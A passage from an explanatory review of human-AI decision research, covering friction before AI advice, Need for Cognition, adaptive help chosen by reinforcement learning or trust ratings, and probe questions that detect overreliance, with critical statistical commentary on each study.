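With friction: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

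Friction made people better at telling good advice from bad (signal-detection sensitivity, d′, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), but also warier of good and bad advice alike (the threshold, c, rose from about −0.5 to −0.2). These figures are rough because they come from published averages, but they suggest that friction is worth having mainly where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

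### Who gained from it?

Participants also answered four questions from the Need for Cognition scale, and Buçinca and colleagues divided them at the median.

| | No friction | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| **High Need for Cognition** | | |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 77% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 29% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 66% | 68% |
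| **Low Need for Cognition** | | |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 9% | 26% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 45% | 44% |

Friction significantly reduced overreliance among people who scored high on liking to think (d = 0.50), but not among low scorers (d = 0.27). The researchers concluded that friction is more helpful to people who like thinking than to those who don't.

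The evidence that friction works better for people who like to think is weaker than it sounds, because the study reports no test of the difference between the groups. Overreliance fell by 20 points among people who scored high on liking to think and by 13 among low scorers. Based on the published standard errors, that 7-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. Both groups also became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers.

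The best support for the conclusion comes from the stricter measure, which required people to choose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, friction raised high scorers' success rate from 2% to 11% and low scorers' from 3% to about 6%. The difference between these gains is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 4, so it isn't significant either.

Without friction, high scorers also followed bad advice more often than low scorers, 77% of the time compared with half. Low scorers weren't better at spotting errors, though. They more often chose a different wrong ingredient, in 38% of these cases compared with 16% for high scorers. The same calculation as before implies that low scorers followed the AI only about 57% of the time when it was right, compared with about 85% for high scorers. So in this experiment, the people who liked thinking behaved more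 like Adler.

### A dilemma for designers

Buçinca and colleagues worried about inequality, because high scorers were already much better at the task and a design that helped them more would widen the gap. If the pattern is real, friction may also fail to reduce overreliance among people who rarely examine advice, since they can spend the 30-second wait thinking about something else.

The researchers suggest giving low scorers stricter friction, and there is some evidence that low scorers would tolerate it. Their trust in the AI was 3.93 out of 5 with or without friction. High scorers trusted the AI less when there was friction (3.56, compared with 3.89) and liked the system less, perhaps because they were already thinking and found the extra steps a nuisance.

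But the experiment didn't test stricter friction, so it can't show whether this would work. The existing designs reduced overreliance on average in both groups, so a designer who cared only about overreliance should give friction to everyone. There would be little reason to use friction at all if the only goal were overall accuracy.

Newer evidence suggests that people who dislike effortful thinking follow bad advice more. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers and an AI assistant secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of their three experiments, access to the AI raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more, and people with lower Need for Cognition, were less likely to override the faulty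 answers. People still followed some faulty answers when they were paid for right answers and given feedback.

This is the reverse of the pattern in the meal experiment, and the link between Need for Cognition and overreliance also varies across other studies. The use of puzzles may partly explain the difference, because people who stop to work through such a puzzle have a good chance of solving it, while thinking hard about a plate of food doesn't reveal how many carbohydrates are in it. Shaw and Nave's result is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show which screen would help.

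### A system that chooses the help

A designer can try several kinds of help on many people and use an algorithm to find which is best for whom, rather than deciding in advance who should get friction. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that lead to high rewards. "Offline" means the training uses data collected earlier, so the software doesn't experiment on people while it learns.

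The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set contains pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other contains running, dancing and rope skipping. A kinesiology expert had decided which set was better. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the worse set and gave a true but irrelevant reason, such as that running is intense.

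Before each question, the system looked up the user's situation, which reinforcement learning calls the state. It had five parts:

- whether the user's Need for Cognition was high or low
- which of four concepts the question turned on: intensity, the person's goal, safety or a medical condition
- whether the AI was uncertain
- whether the user had got more or less than 60% of earlier questions on that concept right
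- whether the user had done well or badly on three questions at the start, without help.

This gives 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. In each state, the system could show the AI's recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, offer both on demand, or give no help.

The reward depended on what the researchers wanted to improve:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is defined the same way for a later test question on the same concept, which the user answers without help. A λ of 0 rewards only accuracy, and a λ of 1 rewards only learning.

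The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with randomly varied help and nine without any. They then used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action brings in each state. For every question in the data, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, s is the state, a is the action, and α controls how far one answer moves the estimate. The term with γ adds the best reward expected from the next state, s′. For accuracy, the researchers set γ to 0, so only the current answer counted. For example, if α was 0.1, a correct answer would raise an estimate of 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. After 200 passes through the data, the system had a policy, which is a list of the action with the highest estimate in each state.

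With γ at 0, the final estimate is close to the share of people who answered correctly with that kind of help in that state. The 256 combinations of state and action had only about 13 observations each on average. If people are right 70% of the time, a share based on 13 answers has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so chance must have decided many of the close comparisons between kinds of help. The learning policy was based on even less data. Each person answered only six test questions after receiving help, for a total of 852 answers across all participants, and the researchers credited each answer to several earlier decisions.

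### What the system chose

The table shows how often each kind of help came out best, as a share of the 32 states for each group.

| Policy and group | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation only | On demand | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, high Need for Cognition | 34% | 19% | 3% | 44% |
| Accuracy, low Need for Cognition | 31% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| Learning, high Need for Cognition | 53% | 3% | 22% | 22% |
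| Learning, low Need for Cognition | 9% | 50% | 31% | 9% |

The learning policies differed greatly between people with high and low Need for Cognition scores. High scorers mostly got the full recommendation, presumably because they would think about it anyway. Low scorers mostly got an explanation without the answer, so they had to reach the answer themselves. To check whether the difference was due to chance, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled the Need for Cognition labels 1,000 times and retrained the system each time. Only about two of the shuffled datasets produced a bigger difference between the groups.

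The accuracy policies for high and low scorers were more alike, and about one shuffle in ten produced a bigger difference (p = 0.10). When the AI was right, both groups usually got its recommendation. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got no help in 81% of states, while low scorers got no help in 38% and help on demand in another 38%.

These two options were nearly the same for low scorers, who clicked to see the AI's suggestion only 21% of the time in the original data, compared with 52% for high scorers. This also casts some doubt on "on demand" as a form of friction, which is meant to make people think harder about advice because they asked for it. If people who dislike effort don't ask, they will avoid the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice.

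### Two tests with new people

Buçinca and colleagues tested the policies on 316 people and then on another 964. Each person got either the version for their level of Need for Cognition or a standard design, and later took a test without help. The second experiment added three conditions: explanations only, randomly chosen help, and a policy that aimed for both accuracy and learning.

| | Right answers with help: high scorers | Right answers with help: low scorers | Later test: high scorers | Later test: low scorers |
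|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Recommendation and explanation | 67% | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Recommendation and explanation | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| Explanation only | 69% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Random help | 68% | 68% | 65% | 62% |
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 77% | 63% | 62% |
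| Learning policy | 67% | 68% | 60% | 62% |
| Combined policy | 72% | 73% | 64% | 62% |

The accuracy policy made both groups more accurate in both experiments than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, the gains were 8 points for high scorers and 5 for low scorers, or roughly 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations. In the second, they were 6 and 10 points, respectively. High scorers in the first experiment and low scorers in the second also did better than the AI alone, which was right a little over 70% of the time.

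A major limitation is that the system measured the AI's "uncertainty" by whether the AI was actually wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. The system could hide bad advice because it had been told which advice was bad. With only two sets of exercises to choose from, software that had that information could instead have recommended the other set and been right every time. A real system would have only an imperfect confidence figure, so it would hide some good advice and show some bad, and the gains would be smaller.

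The results for learning were much weaker. In the first experiment, low scorers got 66% on the later test after using the learning policy, compared with 56% after using the accuracy policy (p = 0.02, a difference of roughly 0.5 standard deviations). High scorers showed no such difference, and neither group did in the second experiment.

Even the one positive result is weak evidence for the learning policy. Low scorers who always saw a recommendation and explanation got 64% on the later test, so the policy beat this ordinary design by only 2 points (d = 0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.48). Most of the 10-point difference between the two policies seems to come from low scores under the accuracy policy. That policy often withheld help when the AI was wrong, but the explanations contained true facts about exercise even then, so people who didn't see them had less to learn from.

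The researchers think the second experiment may have given people too little practice, since it had 15 questions with help instead of 21. They also note that designers know of few kinds of help that reliably teach people anything. In an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they add that the explanations taught facts about exercise but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences, which the task also required.

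In the second experiment, people learned at least as well from explanations alone as from explanations with recommendations. Low scorers who saw only explanations got 66% on the later test, compared with 58% for those who also saw recommendations (p = 0.04). High scorers did about equally well with either. If this holds up, a designer who wants people to learn should show everyone only explanations, without measuring how much each person likes to think.

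However, low scorers who saw only explanations gave the wrong answer in 76% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 59% for those who saw recommendations too. Their overall accuracy was no lower, so they must have done better when the AI was right, answering about 87% of those cases correctly compared with 76%. Their d′ hardly changed, so they had only become more willing to go along with the AI. The explanations probably revealed the AI's choice, because each one praised an exercise from the set that the AI preferred.

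This result also complicates the theory behind friction, which is that people overrely because they don't think. The same people learned more and overrelied more. Across the whole first experiment, the correlation between overreliance and learning was almost zero (0.008). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. Making those people think for longer may not help.

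### How much did Need for Cognition add?

The accuracy policy adapted to the AI's errors, the question, the user's knowledge and the user's Need for Cognition all at once. Neither experiment included a policy that adapted to everything except Need for Cognition, so they can't isolate the trait's contribution. The random condition varied the help without regard to the situation, and the other standard designs never varied it. No participants used the policy meant for the other Need for Cognition group, which would have shown whether matching the policy to the user's group mattered.

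Buçinca and colleagues retrained the system after removing only the two measures of the user's knowledge. They compared the resulting policies but didn't test them on people.

A rough calculation suggests that a policy without the trait would have done nearly as well. Take the high scorers in the first experiment, and suppose that everyone sees the recommendation when the AI is right and nothing when it is wrong. High scorers answered 59% of questions correctly on their own. With a recommendation and explanation, people in this experiment got about 37% right when the AI was wrong. High scorers' overall accuracy of 67% with that design then implies that they got about 79% right when the AI was right. The AI was right 71.4% of the time, so the simple rule would give

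0.714 × 79% + 0.286 × 59% ≈ 73%

The full policy reached 75%, a gain of 8 points. By this estimate, about three-quarters of that gain came from hiding bad advice, and the user's knowledge, the type of question and Need for Cognition together account for the rest.

Need for Cognition seems to have mattered least for accuracy, where the system succeeded, and most for learning, where it mostly failed. The accuracy policies for the two groups differed mainly in whether low scorers got no help or help on demand when the AI was wrong. Low scorers rarely asked for help, so giving them the high scorers' policy would probably have changed little. The learning policies differed more, but they didn't produce more learning than the ordinary design.

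A direct test would be simple to design but would need many participants. Researchers could train a second policy on the same data without the Need for Cognition scores, then randomly assign people to one policy or the other. If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and including the trait raises accuracy by 1 point, researchers would need about 4,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the second experiment, 161 people used the accuracy policy.

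### Password nudges

The closest test of matching friction to a person's way of thinking comes from computer security. Websites encourage stronger passwords with small prompts, or nudges, such as a meter that rates the password as the person types. Like a pause before accepting advice, a nudge interrupts something people would rather finish quickly.

In *Nudge Me Right* (2020), Peer, Egelman and colleagues measured traits related to how people make decisions and used them to predict which of several password nudges would work best for each person. Across two large online studies, personalised nudges could be up to four times as effective as a single nudge given to everyone.

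This result is more encouraging than anything in the research on AI advice, because the personalisation used only traits and the outcome was behaviour rather than preference. But "up to" four times describes the most favourable comparison. Nudges of this kind also tend to have small effects, so the best single nudge may be easy to beat, and four times a small effect may still be modest.

Passwords are also a simpler problem than AI advice, because a stronger password is nearly always better and a nudge only has to push people in that direction. Friction before AI advice has to make people reject bad suggestions and keep good ones, and a trait that predicts who will respond to a nudge doesn't necessarily predict who will become more discerning. The password studies make it more plausible that people with different decision styles respond to different kinds of friction. Showing that matching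 friction to decision style improves reliance on AI would require a similar study that uses advice that is sometimes wrong and measures both overreliance and underreliance.

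## Is it better to adapt to behaviour than to traits?

A designer can find out whether Adler relies too much on the system without asking about his personality. The system could give him some bad advice and check whether he takes it, ask how much he trusts it after each case, or record which kinds of help lead him to right answers. These are all more direct measures of reliance than a trait score. But the system has to observe him for a while before it can adapt, and it usually needs access to the right answers.

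### How stable is overreliance?

Behaviour is a useful basis for adapting only if people who overrely now will also overrely later. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with people who played doctors treating aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle with a list of symptoms and rules that linked symptoms to medicines. A simulated AI suggested the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a less effective one for 20%, and a wrong one for the other 20%. Overreliance meant giving the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one.

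In an experiment with 316 people, those who overrelied more than most in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. The published test statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half of the ranking, compared with 50% by chance. Personality was a weaker predictor. Neither the Big Five nor Need for Cognition significantly predicted who overrelied, though neuroticism (p = 0.07) and Need for Cognition (p = 0.10) came close to significance among people who had no time limit.

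The tendency also depended on the situation. When people saw the AI's suggestion straight away, adding countdown timers raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. In a smaller experiment, the same people worked with and without timers in turn. Their overreliance in a first shift without timers did not predict their overreliance in later shifts (p = 0.64), although this test included only 41 people. If a countdown can change behaviour this much, a fixed trait is unlikely to capture it. However, a profile based on how someone behaves when they have plenty of time may also not apply when they are rushed.

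### Test questions with wrong advice

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried to classify people in less than ten minutes by planting probe questions, where the AI gave wrong advice on purpose. In their first experiment, 147 people spent 20 minutes solving puzzles about treating aliens, under time pressure. During the first half, every fourth puzzle was a probe question, starting with the third.

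Easy test questions separated overreliers from other people better than hard ones did (p = 0.015), as the researchers had expected. Someone who accepts wrong advice on an easy puzzle probably isn't checking it, whereas almost anyone might accept it on a hard one. Easy puzzles where people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's seemed to work best. After two of these, about six minutes in, the researchers could sort people into overreliers and others with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, overall reliance on the AI, Need for Cognition and openness did not change the accuracy.

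The 92% is inflated, so the advantage of behaviour over traits is less clear than it looks. Swaroop and colleagues describe the figure in their introduction as predicting overreliance on later questions, but the outcome in their analysis is overreliance on all the questions in the first half, including the test questions themselves.

The overlap matters because the outcome depends on so few answers. Someone who reached the second test question after six minutes would finish about 12 puzzles in ten minutes. About five of them would come with flawed advice, and two of those five would be the test questions used for the prediction. Now suppose that nobody had any stable tendency, and everyone followed flawed advice half the time at random. Half of the people would accept the advice on both test questions or on neither, and 7 in 8 of them would end up in the predicted group, because only one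 of their other three answers has to go the same way. The rest would accept it once, and a guess about them would be right half the time. The sorting would therefore appear to be right in

1/2 × 7/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 69%

of cases, even though there was nothing to predict. The real figure is well above this, so the test questions do seem to detect something. But it probably comes from only about 37 people, since each participant saw just one of the four types of test question, and the second experiment did not check the sorting. The two-thirds who stayed in the same half of the ranking in the earlier study may be a better guide to how well early behaviour predicts later behaviour.

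The overlap also makes the comparison with traits unfair. A questionnaire score can't contain part of the outcome, and once the test answers had accounted for most of the outcome, there was little left for personality to explain.

These questions also can't detect underreliance. To tell Brandt from someone who checks the advice, a designer would need to add questions where the AI is right and the user is likely to be wrong at first.

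Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for workplaces. An investigator edits an AI's responses, or instructs it to make a mistake, and flags the users who accept the result. They define a drill more strictly than Swaroop and colleagues define a test question, because the user must be able to do better without the AI. This is fairer to the user, since there is little point in flagging a doctor for accepting a bad diagnosis she would have reached herself. Giving wrong advice on purpose raises ethical concerns, and drills also have the practical problem that doctors may realise a patient is fake.

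### Different help for overreliers and careful users

Swaroop and colleagues then used the sorting to decide what help to give. They used data from their 2024 study to find the kind of help that produced the most accurate answers in each of eight situations, and chose the quicker kind if two were about equal.

| | AI certain, easy puzzle | AI certain, hard puzzle | AI uncertain, easy puzzle | AI uncertain, hard puzzle |
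|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliers | AI first | AI first | No AI | No AI |
| Other users | Own answer first | AI first | AI first | AI first |

The policy for overreliers hid the AI's suggestion when the AI was uncertain. The policy for other users showed it, on the theory that careful people can rule out a wrong medicine and save themselves some work. As in the reinforcement-learning system that used Need for Cognition, the AI counted as "uncertain" only when its suggestion was wrong, so the policy for overreliers hid every wrong suggestion and no correct ones.

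In the second experiment, 526 people got random help until they had answered two test questions. Some then got the policy for their own group, and others got the other group's policy, the AI's suggestion first on every puzzle, or more random help. The researchers gave one point for the best medicine and half a point for one that worked less well, then subtracted the AI's average score.

| Help after the test questions | Overreliers | Other users | Everyone |
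|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's policy | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Other group's policy | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| AI first, always | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Random | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the policy designed for them than with any of the alternatives, and they outperformed the AI. Across all users, however, the tailored version was no better than always showing the AI first, and the differences between the four conditions were not significant (p = 0.11). Careful users, if anything, did worse with the policy meant for them than in the other three conditions.

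Hiding wrong advice could explain the whole gain for overreliers. The AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, and in the 2024 study, people under time pressure scored 0.51 without AI. If overreliers scored about 0.2 on puzzles where they saw wrong advice, hiding it would raise their score on those puzzles by about 0.3 and their overall score by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. That is the difference between their own policy and always showing the AI first.

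So why not hide wrong advice from everyone? The experiment contains the data to answer this, because some careful users got the overreliers' policy as the "wrong" one. They scored +0.08 with it. According to the published statistics, about 45% of the people in this analysis were overreliers, so giving everyone the overreliers' policy would have scored about

0.45 × 0.03 + 0.55 × 0.08 ≈ 0.06

compared with 0.04 for tailoring. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the crossover that would justify two policies. Careful users were also significantly faster with the overreliers' policy, at 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. In a 20-minute shift with patients waiting, that counts for a good deal.

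A crossover might still appear with a realistic AI, because hiding its uncertain suggestions would also hide some good ones, and this might hurt careful users more than overreliers.

### When adapting changes the behaviour

Some careful users stopped being careful under the policy meant for them, which was a worse side effect than slowness. After the switch, careful users on this policy followed 41% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 18% for similar users who kept getting random help. Some ignored the AI completely, while others accepted nearly all its suggestions. They also found the AI less helpful than careful users on the overreliers' policy did.

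Swaroop and colleagues suspect that the policy switch in the second experiment came too early. In the first experiment, people got ten minutes of mixed help before the policy changed, and the careful ones learned to check the AI's suggestions before using them. In the second half, these careful people followed about 22% of wrong suggestions whichever policy they got. In the second experiment, the policy changed after about six minutes, perhaps before this habit had formed. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in other ways, so the explanation is tentative.

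A system that quickly classifies a user as careful and then relaxes its safeguards may create the overreliance it was supposed to prevent, and it won't detect this unless it keeps testing. The weakness of a trait score is that it stays the same however much the user's behaviour changes.

### Traits that came and went

Participants in these experiments also filled in personality questionnaires, so the results show how consistently each trait predicted overreliance on almost the same task.

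| Trait | 2024 study | 2025, first experiment | 2025, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for Cognition | Lower in overreliers, not significant | Lower (p = 0.038) | Lower, not significant (p = 0.13) |
| Openness | No link | Lower (p = 0.020) | No link |
| Neuroticism | Lower, not significant | No link | Probably lower (p < 0.001) |
| Agreeableness | No link | No link | Higher (p = 0.022) |
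| Actively open-minded thinking | Not measured | Not measured | Lower (p < 0.001) |

Overreliers probably had lower neuroticism, although Swaroop and colleagues report higher neuroticism in a heading and lower neuroticism in the text beneath it. The heading is more likely to be the mistake because the coefficient in the text is negative, as it was in the 2024 study.

None of the Big Five traits was significant twice. The link with Need for Cognition was at least in the same direction each time, as it was in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The links are also weaker than the printed coefficients. The first experiment in 2025 gives −0.41 for Need for Cognition with a p-value of 0.038, but a correlation that strong among 147 people would have a far lower p-value. A correlation of about −0.17 would match the reported p-value.

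Part of the inconsistency must come from the measurements. The questionnaires were short, with only four items for Need for Cognition and ten for the whole Big Five, and the second experiment classified people by just two answers. Actively open-minded thinking did well despite this. It is a plausible predictor, since someone unwilling to consider evidence against their own view might also be slow to look for evidence against the AI's. But only one experiment has measured it, and similar results for the other traits have not held up across experiments.

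In both 2025 experiments, the overreliers also said afterwards that they had put in less effort and had felt less choice about taking part. This suggests that their overreliance had as much to do with how they felt about the task as with their personality, although doing the task carelessly may also have affected how they described it.

### Adapting to reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason adapt the AI's help to the user's current level of trust instead of sorting people into types. The same person can get different help after the AI makes a mistake than after a run of successes. In their experiments, people answered 30 questions each. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

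Doctors had accepted more misdiagnoses when their trust was high and rejected more correct diagnoses when it was low. This earlier finding suggested a rule. If trust is below 5, the system adds a short argument for its answer. If trust is above 8, it adds a reason why the answer might be wrong, such as a symptom that fits another disease better. Between those levels, it adds nothing.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared this with never giving explanations and with giving them every time. They had 30 laypeople per condition for science questions and 20 doctors per condition for diagnoses.

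| Task and AI | Argument for the answer, when trust was low | Argument against it, when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, well-calibrated AI, 71% right | Reduced underreliance; giving it every time increased underreliance | Reduced overreliance |
| Science questions, overconfident AI, 64% right | Reduced underreliance the most | Reduced overreliance; giving it every time did worse than never giving it |
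| Diagnoses by doctors, well-calibrated AI, 71% right | Reduced underreliance; giving it every time made doctors less accurate | Reduced overreliance |

When trust was low, supporting arguments reduced underreliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. A group of doctors and a group of laypeople who got both kinds, each at the appropriate level of trust, did better than people who got only one.

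Srinivasan and Thomason also tested friction with laypeople using the well-calibrated AI. A ten-second wait before the final decision reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low had little effect. This fits the earlier evidence that friction makes people warier.

A later experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. At moments of low trust, adapting reduced underreliance from 65% to 44%, and at moments of high trust, it reduced overreliance from 56% to 42%. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58% to 68%. These figures count only the questions where the person first disagreed with the AI, so the improvement over a whole session would be smaller.

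These results are better than any achieved by adapting to traits. The experiments also include a condition in which everyone gets the same explanation, which most trait studies lack. But the significance tests compare the adaptive version with no explanations, not with explanations every time, so the evidence that adapting matters is weaker than the evidence that explanations help.

The comparison at moments of low or high trust has another problem because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but couldn't assign their trust levels. People whose trust falls below 5 when they always see explanations, some of which are misleading, may differ from those whose trust falls that low without explanations. A few people with persistently low trust also made many of the decisions. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged each person's results first, they saw similar trends, but most conditions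 had fewer than ten people with enough decisions to count.

Like the questionnaire cut-offs for overtrust, the rule doesn't account for whether low or high trust is justified. Laypeople alone got 67% of the science questions right and the AI got 64%, so those who trusted it little had some reason for their low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability.

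Users' trust may also stay the same when the system changes. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a test system that tracks both the user's trust and its own reliability. When the system's performance got worse, users' trust stayed the same on 16 of 25 occasions. A rule based only on trust ratings would miss such drops in performance.

### Can a system infer trust without asking?

Few doctors would agree to rate their trust after every patient. Asking did not seem to affect reliance itself, since laypeople who gave no ratings made about as many errors of reliance as those who did. But it takes time, so Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a system could estimate trust from what had happened in the session. One of their methods keeps a running score that rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong:

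τₜ = r(2aₜ − 1) + (1 − r)τₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r controls how quickly old results fade. If r is 0.2 and the score is 0.4, a right answer raises it to 0.52 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.12.

The researchers tested this and four other methods on 30 sessions that they had not used to build the methods. The estimates correlated with people's reported trust at only about 0.25 to 0.51. The researchers also measured how well each method found moments of low and high trust, using the F1 score, which combines the share of such moments that the method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. No method scored above 0.5. A method with that score might miss half of the moments when Adler trusts the AI too much, and half of its warnings might come at the wrong time.

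These methods relied mostly on whether the AI had been right, not on how the person was working. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded much more detail, logging the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers and counted how many ended up in people's work.

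Liu and colleagues found that people who let more errors through often skipped reading the task at the start, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. More careful people read the instructions first and edited what they pasted. A designer who knows these signs can look for them without trust ratings or planted errors. But the study identified them by grouping the behaviour of people whose errors had already been counted. Liu and colleagues offer the patterns as a first step towards detecting overreliance during use, and did not test an interface that responds to them.

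### Learning what helps each person

A system can also learn which kinds of help lead to right answers without any theory of trust or overreliance. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Modiste, a tool that does this for one person at a time, starting with no information about them.

Before each question, Modiste estimates how likely the person is to make an error with each kind of help. One version finds the most similar questions the person has already answered and averages the error rate for each kind of help. Suppose someone got one of five similar biology questions wrong when shown a language model's answer, and three of five wrong without it. The estimates are 20% and 60%, so Modiste would usually show the model's answer. It also sometimes chooses help that it has rarely tried, because otherwise a few early errors could lead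 it to avoid a useful kind of help for the whole session.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this on 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images, with help from an image classifier, from other people's answers, or from neither. With the version of Modiste described above, people made significantly fewer errors than with any single kind of help. They also did better than people who got a shared policy that the researchers had built from the results of ten earlier participants.

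The task practically guaranteed some gain from varying the help. The researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted some of the images so that the classifier was good with deer and cats, other people's answers were good with horses and frogs, and nobody needed help with birds. The best help therefore depended much more on the animal than on the person. A designer who knew this could have written one policy for everyone, and the experiment's shared policy may have done worse than Modiste only because it was a poor version of such a policy. In simulations, Modiste's advantage also depended on how it made its estimates, and a version that assumed linear relationships did worse on these images than the shared policy.

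The other 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and foreign policy, with or without a language model. This is a fairer test because people really differ in what they know. Modiste learned not to show the model's answers to some people who were good at mathematics when they answered mathematics questions, where the model was weak. But on average, people using Modiste did no better than those who always saw the model's answer.

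Both tests were small, with five people per condition for the images and ten for the questions. Bhatt and colleagues compared errors only on the last ten questions, so the results leave out the mistakes people made while Modiste was still trying things out. Those early mistakes could cancel out the benefit in a single session of 60 questions, though they matter little for a tool that someone uses every day.

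Modiste also needs the right answer soon after each decision, but in a clinic that answer may not be available for months. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that Modiste assumes a person will keep responding to the same help in the same way, although each experience with the AI can change the person's trust. Careful users in the 2025 alien experiment seem to have changed in this way.

### Could traits supply a starting guess?

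Behavioural methods have no data on a new user, but a questionnaire can provide a guess before the first case. The system could start with that guess and revise it as it observes what the person does.

An invented example shows how much this might add. Suppose half of all users are overreliers, who accept wrong advice on 70% of test questions, and the others accept it on 20%. A questionnaire identifies the right group 60% of the time, which was the break-even rate in the earlier example of the forced pause. If the system combines the evidence in the best possible way, it sorts this share of users correctly:

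| Test questions answered | Test questions only | Test questions and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 78.7% |
| 4 | 86.8% | 86.8% |

The questionnaire adds ten percentage points at the start but almost nothing once the user has answered a single test question, because a score that predicts so weakly rarely changes the conclusion. A better questionnaire would stay useful for longer, but no trait in the alien experiments predicted overreliance strongly enough to suggest that one exists. Swaroop and colleagues' participants took about six minutes to answer two test questions, so a questionnaire would have to be quick to be worth using.

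The advantage of adapting to traits would be greatest for people who use a system only once, since there is no time to learn from their behaviour. But Nimmo and colleagues pointed out that these people are also the least likely to fill in a questionnaire.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) is the closest test of the idea. Chung and Yang measured 28 characteristics of 130 people, who then searched drone images for threats with help from an unreliable detector and rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. They sorted participants into three types by how their trust changed. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust sensibly in response to the detector's performance, "oscillators" swung back and forth, and "disbelievers" never trusted the detector much.

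Seven characteristics differed between the types, including extraversion, neuroticism and how well people expected the detector to perform. A model that used these seven predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. However, 91 of the 130 people were Bayesian decision makers, so always guessing that type would be just as accurate and would need no questionnaires. The model may still pick out some of the unusual users, which is what a designer would want.

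Some of the links may still be real. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), an earlier experiment with 45 people, disbelievers also expected less from automation than the other two types, and they were less extraverted than oscillators. Expectations of automation relate more directly to the task than the Big Five do, and a designer could ask about them in a question or two.

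Starting guesses do work in other fields. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a method in which a language model makes the first guess about a person's preferences. Before the model had seen any of a person's choices, its predictions of them beat an uninformed guess by 5 to 40 percentage points on every dataset. But people's preferences may be much easier to guess than whether they will notice a wrong diagnosis.

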